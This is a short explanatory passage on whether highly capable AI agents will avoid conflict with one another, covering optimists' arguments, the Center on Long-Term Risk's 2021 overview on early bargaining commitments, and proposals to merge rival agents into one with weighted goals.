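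The optimists' most general reply is that these problems can be left to more capable agents. Avoiding war is useful to almost anyone with goals, so such agents should look hard for ways to do it, and they have options that governments lack, such as disclosing secrets only to a rival that has already committed itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 overview also says that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate. But it says the first powerful systems may have to bargain before such agents exist, perhaps with little time, and may adopt habits or make commitments that their successors can't undo.

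Some optimists expect the agents to merge into one that pursues both sides' goals, which would leave it nobody to fight. But its makers must first decide how much weight to give each side's goals. A side that expects to win a war will ask for more weight, just as it would ask for better odds in a lottery.
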